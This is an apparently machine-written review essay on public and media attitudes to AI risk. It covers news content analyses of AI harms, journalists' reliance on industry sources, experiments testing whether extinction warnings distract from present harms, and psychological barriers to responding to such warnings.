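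Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In Public First's poll, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Dreksler and colleagues had already found that people in China and India were often more positive than those in the United States and Britain. Their review relies mainly on North American and European studies, and they describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in AI surveys. Most of what researchers know about public fear of AI therefore comes from the countries where people are most pessimistic about it.

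## What news coverage says about AI risk, and whom it quotes

Most of what the public hears about AI risk comes through the news. In the samples researchers have studied, existential risk is a small part of the coverage, well behind jobs, misuse and bias, and people who work for companies are the most common sources. The researchers counted what outlets publish to test whether journalists frighten readers with talk of killer robots or print whatever AI companies tell them, as critics claim.

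### How content analysis works

Content analysis means sorting a large number of texts into fixed categories and counting them, as McCombs and Shaw did with news of the 1968 campaign. Researchers first choose outlets and dates, then search for articles by keyword, which always brings in irrelevant material. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language outlets for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". They tried four automatic filters, and the best left 8,924 articles that were really about AI.

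The researchers then define their categories, and two or more people code the same articles separately to check that the definitions are clear. Simple agreement is misleading when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 10% of articles at random as mentioning extinction, they will still agree on about 82% of articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

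Language models now do much of the labeling, because few research teams can read 30,000 articles. Researchers test a model by comparing its labels with those people gave to a few hundred texts. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so both must be high for a model to score well.

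Content analysis measures what outlets printed. Only research on readers can show whether they read an article and whether it convinced them. In one such study, which Huber describes for the University of Zurich, people remained aware of present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. A simple count of articles also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item that few people saw.

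### Which risks outlets cover

Allaham and colleagues, who think regulators should use news reports as evidence of AI's harms, made one of the most detailed counts. They collected links to 921,057 online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained at least one of 40 keywords, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". After they removed press-release sites and other unsuitable sources, 178,172 remained. They could download only 31,252 of these because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

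GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, then picked out the 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm, about 40% of those downloaded. They came from 105 outlets in six countries. The model summarised each harm and put it into one of seven categories from the AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers compiled from 56 existing lists of AI risks. On 300 harms that Allaham and colleagues had sorted by hand, the model's average F1 score was 0.90 out of 1.

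The table gives the percentage of articles reporting any harm that reported each kind of risk, by country. An article could count in several categories. The column for all six countries is calculated from Allaham and colleagues' article counts.

| Risk category | All six | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
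| Malicious use | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Socioeconomic harm ranks first partly because the category is broad, covering lost jobs, inequality, artists whose work loses value, reckless competition between developers, weak regulation and pollution. Malicious use covers propaganda, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and the loss of human independence, ranks last. Yet in Pew's survey, worried Americans who described the main risk in their own words most often wrote about a loss of human abilities and relationships.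 The categories don't match exactly, but the contrast suggests that people do not simply repeat the risks that outlets cover most.

The evidence for differences between countries is limited. The Israeli sample had 266 articles and the South African one 206, and a single outlet supplied more than 70% of each (the *Jerusalem Post* and the *Daily Maverick*). South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may therefore reflect the interests of one newsroom. Almost two-thirds of all the articles came from the United States, so the overall figures mostly reflect American coverage.

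### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets using political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Compared with left-leaning outlets, right-leaning outlets devoted a larger share of their harm coverage to malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and to discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). They devoted a smaller share to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%). The shares for misinformation were nearly equal.

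Right-wing and left-wing outlets often meant different things by the same risk. On discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a woman, eight months pregnant, who was wrongfully arrested after facial recognition misidentified her. On misuse, right-wing outlets feared that the government would use AI to promote left-wing ideas, while left-wing outlets feared the spread of far-right conspiracy theories.

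In coverage of system safety, left-wing outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Right-wing outlets wrote more about dangerous capabilities, mass harm and extinction. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no count, so their evidence shows how the coverage differed more clearly than how much it differed.

Only 5.8% of the American articles came from outlets rated "right", and about nine in ten of those came from just five websites, including Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. *Forbes* and *Fortune* were in the "right-center" group, which covered socioeconomic harm the most (40.2%). The results for the right therefore describe a few combative websites rather than what most conservative Americans read.

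Politicians can't assume that the left and right will support the same law just because both worry about AI bias. A law against discrimination in lending, for example, would do nothing for someone who complains that a chatbot is "woke".

### How much coverage is about extinction

None of the seven categories is specifically for existential risk. Stories about AI pursuing its own goals are counted under system safety, along with stories about software that doesn't work. A related preprint, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), gave existential risk its own category, which included human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI that acts against human interests. It used the same database and period but covered 27 countries, so the two papers overlap and do not independently confirm each other.

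Of 16,312 articles that reported harms, 7.24% reported existential risks. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Environmental risks were the least reported, at 1.86%. The share of articles reporting existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and was 6.7% in North America. Worldwide, it was 9.1% in right-wing outlets and 6.8% in left-wing ones.

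These percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. Articles on existential risk make up just under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles the team downloaded.

The figure is approximate. The two human coders agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.97, but the model's average F1 was only 0.60. The team kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the true cases, and in some of those just over 60% of its labels were correct. Missed articles and wrongly added ones partly cancel out, so the overall share can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong. For example, if 100 articles concerned extinction, a model with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65 would find 70 of them and wrongly add about 38 others, for a total of about 108. Small differences, such as the one between left and right, are less reliable.

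Before ChatGPT, the subject was even rarer in leading American newspapers. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent. Just five mentioned a fear of massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough.

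Fear of losing control of AI is an old theme in the press. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about loss of control, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

All these samples end in 2024 or earlier, so they miss the press reports of August 2025 about suicides involving chatbots and those of 2026 about AI agents hacking into companies. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of stories between January 2025 and June 2026 concerned AI, compared with around 2% for climate change. If existential risk still made up 3% of AI stories, it would appear in roughly one news story in 350. This is only a rough guide, because the share may well have risen since 2024.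 But it shows how AI can be covered heavily while its gravest risks remain a minor subject, which matters if people's priorities follow the volume of coverage.

### Whom journalists quote

Complaints about industry influence on AI coverage are older than ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study from Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Most articles started from an industry concern, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, an article in a British trade publication, reported that journalists and commentators rarely acknowledged the debates about AI's effects. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* cites an earlier finding that academics made up only about 17% of sources.

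In their sample of American newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues found at least one source from a company or business in 155 of 208 articles, or 75%. Experts who did not work for a company appeared in 134. Government officials and politicians appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in 8.

The tone of an article varied with its sources. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either as its seller or as a university researcher developing it. When everyone cited had a stake, 71% of articles mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% when no one did. Seven of the eight articles that cited activists mainly emphasised costs.

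An article's subject could account for both its sources and its tone, so the sources may not determine the tone on their own. A reporter writing about a useful medical tool will call the people who built it, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call a civil rights group. Some reporters also wrote critically without quoting a critic. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake mainly emphasised costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

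A later count suggests that company voices still dominated coverage after ChatGPT. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) looked at *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% in civil society organisations. These percentages carry less weight than a full study's would, because Barakat gives no sample size and works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology. They also can't show a trend from Vicsek and colleagues' 75%, because that figure is a share of articles, not people.

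Some industry sources warn about AI, including executives who say that it could kill everyone and safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. Coverage with a high share of company sources can therefore still include warnings, but the people giving them often work for the companies whose products they are warning about. Campaigners who want to restrict those companies seldom appear.

### Newsroom habits that shape warnings

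Editors prefer new events, which puts forecasts at a disadvantage, and published coverage reflects this. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 90% of articles focused on the present and only five of 208 were entirely about the future. The amount of coverage also followed events and rose sharply in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about health chatbots. Most described isolated cases rather than wider effects on society, and those that mentioned risks usually treated them as incidents of poor information. But professional outlets were more likely than ordinary users to give the wider context, so the focus on single cases is not limited to journalists.

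The best-supported habit is reporters' reliance on companies as sources. The 2018 British study found it directly, and later counts of sources support the finding. The reason is probably that a product launch gives a reporter a date, a spokesperson and a finished press release, though this is conjecture. An academic who thinks that AI companies test their products badly can offer none of these unless she publishes something. Reliance on companies may also help warnings from inside them get coverage, since reporters treat a chief executive's remarks as news.

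There is less evidence about balance, the custom of setting one expert against another. Barakat found that *The New York Times* typically presented academics and campaigners as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. This fits a routine in which the company makes a claim and an outsider doubts it. It is conjecture that reporters also give equal space to people who believe AI threatens extinction and people who doubt it, and so make expert opinion look evenly split. This would be a milder fault than false balance on climate change, because AI researchers do disagree. But a debate between someone who is certain of doom and someone who thinks it absurd would still leave out the many researchers who put the chance at around 10%.

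Headlines about AI risk may generally be stronger than the articles beneath them, but this too is conjecture. There are isolated examples, such as *The Argument*'s headline that voters who expect extinction "don't care", when its poll showed only that they had not put AI among their top two issues. Editors have a motive to exaggerate, since frightening headlines attract clicks. If the habit is common, it would also distort research. Vicsek and colleagues note that most studies of coverage after ChatGPT rely on headlines or parts of articles because there is so much to read. Some of those studies report more emphasis on risk than before, but part of that increase could be in the headlines alone.

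### Sensational, or too close to industry?

The Reuters Institute considers both complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. It acknowledges that there are plenty of sensational stories about killer robots and existential risk, but concludes that research mostly supports the complaint about industry. The counts of sources also support it, as does the low share of coverage about existential risk, which would be much higher if journalists wrote about doom at every opportunity.

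The tone of coverage is also weak evidence of sensationalism. Piper and Pearman found that North American outlets drew cautionary lessons from AI stories more often than outlets in China, India and the Middle East. But they estimated that 33.1% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 40.8% of other stories from the same outlets. North American journalists seem to be negative in general, and slightly less so about AI. The other stories came from the same keyword search, so they are not a random sample of the news.

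Piper and Pearman also adjusted for how negative each article was, which cut the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. This adjustment is harder to interpret. A story about a dangerous AI system is negative because of the danger, so adjusting for its tone may remove some of the concern about AI that Piper and Pearman wanted to measure.

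The charge that reporting on AI is uncritical also needs some qualification. In the sample from 2021 and 2022, Vicsek and colleagues found that most articles contained no grand promises, and that complaints about AI falling short of expectations were more common than hype. Even *The Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three newspapers, ran articles attacking hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes similar results from newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. Journalists in those countries were more critical than is usually claimed, but they often wrote as if the advance of AI were inevitable, and readers who accept that would have little reason to ask politicians to slow it down.

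These counts can't show whether coverage exaggerates the danger, because that depends on how large the danger is. Even 3% of AI stories may be too many if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but 3% seems too few if the chance is one in ten.

The two faults can also occur in the same article. If a chief executive says his company's next product might threaten humanity, and a reporter prints the remark without checking it, the article is alarming and also repeats an industry claim. The reporter can address either fault by asking the executive for evidence and quoting someone who does not work for him.

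## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Since 2023, several well-known critics of the AI industry have argued that warnings about extinction take attention from people whom AI is already hurting (the distraction thesis). According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe. In experiments, people who read about extinction did not consistently rate present harms as less serious. There is much less evidence about how such warnings affect editors, funders and legislators.

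### The argument and its premises

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter drew one of its first objections from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

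The journal *Nature* took a similar line in an editorial that June. It concluded: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." It also claimed that the idea of an all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial's conclusion in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) and disagrees with it.

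Bender and Alex Hanna, also of DAIR, worried more about regulators than readers. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that reports from corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* covers a paper by ethicists who also blamed reporters for inviting such predictions.

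These critics have different audiences in mind, but their argument needs the same four premises:

1. Readers, editors, funders and legislators have a limited amount of attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of it.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Policy on present harms is worse as a result.

Nobody disputes the second premise. The third, that attention given to extinction would otherwise go to present harms, is harder to establish, and critics have mostly asserted it without testing it. Someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read about football, and a committee that spends a morning on the subject might otherwise have discussed broadband.

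### How far issues compete

Communication researchers have good evidence for the first premise. Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast at the time ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories. Even when pollsters set no limit, the average respondent named no more than four or five important issues.

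Zhu then compared weekly news coverage with poll answers on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, from June 1990 to April 1991. Some of these issues drew public attention from each other, while in other cases one issue drew attention from another but did not lose attention to it.

*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) found a similar pattern over a longer period. In Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020, issues mainly competed with one another. But "postmaterialist" issues, which concern things like rights and the quality of life more than income or physical safety, were more likely to rise together. AI raises both postmaterialist worries, such as bias and privacy, and material ones, such as lost jobs and extinction, so the finding gives no clear prediction.

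These researchers also studied competition between separate issues. A respondent who fears biased software and one who fears extinction may both answer "AI" in a Gallup poll, so their fears would count toward the same total. But competition within a subject also happens. In the four months after the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, media attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, the other main target of blame.

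### What people thought after reading about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the thesis on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). This is the research on apocalyptic warnings that Huber describes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

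Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

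In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three measures.

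The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses at once makes a few false positives likely.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
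| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

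The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, without making them think it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too.

One result does fit the distraction thesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less, out of ten, if they happened. After the adjustment, this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment did not repeat it, and deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible change of between roughly −0.2 and +0.4 points. A simple average of the two experiments is still a fall of about 0.16 points, so a small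 effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

In the third experiment, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought immediate harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found a similar order when 330 Americans described their fears in their own words. Lost job opportunities came up 144 times, and uncontrollable AI, which ranked fourth, came up 49 times.

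The experiments have limits as a test of the thesis. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly. They also judged how likely or serious an outcome was, which is close to being worried about it but not the same. And they answered after a single exposure, whereas the critics complain about years of headlines.

The choice of control group is a subtler problem. An article about extinction in a newspaper takes the place of another article, perhaps one about wrongful arrests, but in the comparison with the control group it replaced nothing. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms would be more useful for the third premise, because it would show the effect of an editor choosing one article over the other.

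The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but does not settle whether talk of extinction diverts institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention from present harms.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Extinction takes up too small a share of news coverage to displace much else. In a study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found that existential risks made up about 3.5% of the risk labels a model gave to news articles. If all those mentions had been about other risks instead, coverage of other risks would have been less than 4% larger. The real loss could be greater if stories about extinction are more prominent, because a front-page story displaces more than a paragraph on page 12. But Allaham and colleagues also found that the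 press emphasized tangible effects on society more than research papers did.

Most of the evidence on funders and legislators comes from before-and-after comparisons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) judged the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, relying heavily on a 2023 comparison by Grunewald. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. Grunewald works in AI governance, admits to being closer to the existential-risk side, and posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers share that concern.

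Grunewald looked at whether concern about present harms fell after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant of $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

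Grunewald also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards, estimating how searches for 14 topics changed when searches for existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. Among the other four, searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The effects were modest, at most 0.4 standard deviations. With so few topics, the pattern may be chance, but the quarrel over extinction may have brought more attention to the critics than to the harms they wanted people to discuss.

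Each of these indicators is weak, as Grunewald acknowledged. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, so attention to present harms could have grown in 2023 even if talk of extinction slowed that growth. The search model depends on there being no hidden factor that affects both kinds of search, and there probably is one. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so grants from August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the spring. The comparison also covers well under a year.

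One of Grunewald's examples, however, suggests that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to those problems. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning and compare the event to a climate summit that gives global warming priority over local air pollution. This defence is reasonable only if ministers then give the other processes comparable time.

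### Whether the talk serves AI companies

*Nature* also claims that talk of extinction helps technology companies, including financially. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the rise in worry about existential risk. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that exaggerated its products' dangers would take a risk, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

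An executive can benefit from a warning about the future because it makes the product sound powerful and can lead to promises that require little of the company. Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

But a company can benefit just as much from the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in late 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint around the time of the Bletchley summit. Meta and Cohere were both developing large AI models, which proposals to prevent extinction would have restricted. The companies' interests therefore do little to settle whether the claim is true.

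### Substitutes or complements

In economics, two goods are substitutes if people who buy more of one buy less of the other, like butter and margarine. They are complements if demand for one increases demand for the other, like printers and ink. According to the distraction thesis, worries about AI are substitutes. Its opponents think they are complements, for reasons involving psychology, policy and the risks themselves.

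The psychological reason is that learning of a new danger from AI rarely makes the others seem less serious. Hoes and Gilardi's results give little support, for AI, to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which predicts that new worries displace old ones. Their first experiment suggests that worry about one AI risk increases worry about others, though the third found only a smaller increase that could be due to chance.

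Some argue that the same policies often help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *TIME*, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law that makes developers test a model before release and holds them responsible for the damage it does could cover both biased decisions and helping someone make a biological weapon. Price adds that decisions about technology tend to constrain later ones, so rules for today's systems will shape what governments can do about more powerful systems.

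Present harms and extinction risks may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could make other existential dangers worse, without any system escaping human control. For example, misinformation could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a nuclear crisis. Someone who accepts this has reason to work on misinformation even if they care only about extinction.

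In 2023 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, co-wrote AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, an attack on the pause letter. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction would distract from present harms, and that he had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the fear that it would distract individuals from the fear that it would distract the coalitions that lobby for policy, and said that neither had come true. His main example was Biden's executive order, which had benefited both safety and ethics campaigners even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

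Some measures against present harms do compete with measures against extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a regulator mainly worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and abuse from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. The first would hire people who can audit datasets, and the second would want engineers who can test whether a model deceives its developers, so an agency with a small budget has to choose.

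### The critics' reply

Critics can accept Hoes and Gilardi's findings and reply that their main concern was never the effect on readers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give a version of this reply in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, where they say the idea already shapes policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who warns of existential risk, later chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms from the largest models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil write that critics believe the debate uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that could do more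 good elsewhere.

Money is part of the complaint. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, puts the Future of Life Institute's funding for work on existential risk at over $600 million. That is about three times what the ten philanthropies promised for addressing present harms.

These examples are good evidence for the second premise, that existential risk takes up officials' time and donors' money. They are weaker evidence for the third, because a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, not a campaign against biased software. Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to accept, since they call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI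 to develop faster.

The critics have a better argument about responsibility. The DAIR statement says that the people who build AI systems are accountable, not the systems themselves. If officials come to think of AI as a force that might escape, they may spend just as much time on it but ask less about who scraped the data or fired the workers. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's ratings nor Grunewald's search figures would detect this change. Still, it is unclear whether warnings about extinction have this effect. The pause letter was addressed to AI developers and said that decisions about the technology should not be left to unelected technology leaders, and the DAIR statement agreed with it on that point.

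Price has a different objection, which would apply even if some distraction does occur. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit for a threat to the whole species: the risk that passengers accept in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A critic who dismisses existential risk as a distraction would have to be extremely confident that the chance is below that. By this reasoning, people could have to take any wild claim seriously if the disaster it described were big enough. Price replies that AI researchers' estimates of the risk are far from tiny.

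His principle sets only a minimum, however, and can't determine how a committee should divide its time. A critic could agree that somebody should study extinction and still think that three sessions out of four is too many for a summit to spend on it. Answering that critic requires estimating how likely each harm is and how much the extra attention would reduce it, and the two sides already disagree about those estimates. Grunewald concluded that the two sides would do better to argue about the size of the risks.

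### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophic ones

The same four premises could also support the reverse claim, that talk of present harms draws concern away from extinction. Existential risk has the smaller share of news coverage and of the fears people mention unprompted, so if AI risks compete for attention, existential risk may be losing it to present harms. Its low share is not evidence of displacement, though, because people may find extinction less likely.

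Hoes and Gilardi's design could test whether reading about immediate harms changes concern about extinction, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks. But their distraction hypothesis and the results they report for it are about how extinction headlines affect views of immediate harms. The reverse effect can differ, as Zhu's one-way results show. An article about a chatbot that gives bad advice might make AI seem too incompetent to threaten human existence, or it might make readers doubt that companies can control what they build.

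People who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have particular reason to worry that attention to present harms will distract from their warnings, because legislators who pass a law against one such harm could feel that they have dealt with AI. A halt, by contrast, would also limit some present harms, or at least delay new ones. Local disputes over data centers, the dominant AI issue in the 2026 American midterm campaign, could similarly distract legislators from warnings about both extinction and present harms.

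California is the closest thing to a real case. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could prove just as disruptive, which sounds like the distraction thesis. He also said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, an objection that had nothing to do with present harms competing for limited attention.

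## Experiments on which warnings alarm people and which move them to act

One frightening article about AI can raise a reader's estimate of the danger within minutes. The effect on support for regulation is usually smaller, and researchers have barely tested whether such an article leads readers to sign a petition or write to a legislator. Campaigners therefore rely partly on experiments on other subjects, such as smoking and climate change, and partly on theories about why warnings of extinction have not had more effect on the public.

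### Four explanations for a weak response

Trippenbach and colleagues think three psychological barriers stop people from engaging with talk of extinction: avoidance of thoughts of death, poor understanding of exponential growth, and a lack of personal experience to relate the danger to. They use a fourth idea, the availability of examples, to explain why stories about present harms do better. They acknowledge that they took the theories about death and personal experience from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that either applies to AI.

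Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people respond by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a slogan like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the warning. Their evidence comes from areas such as cancer care and advertising, and the theory is less secure than they suggest. In one of its classic experiments, thinking about their own death made Americans favour a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Researchers at 21 laboratories repeated the experiment for Many Labs 4 and did not find the effect, though some of the theory's defenders dispute their analysis.

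There is better evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as large after three years. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes that every six months will add the same amount expects it to be only 7 times as large. Psychologists have found errors like this since the 1970s, even among educated people who know about the bias. This bias could make a forecast of rapid AI progress sound absurd. But on its own it would make AI development seem slow, and about two-thirds of Americans already think it is too fast. They may still underestimate how far AI will advance in three more years. To test whether this matters, researchers would have to correct the error in one group and see whether concern rose.

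As with job losses, people see AI in general as more of a threat to society than to themselves. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, found that 43% of its participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought so for the average American.

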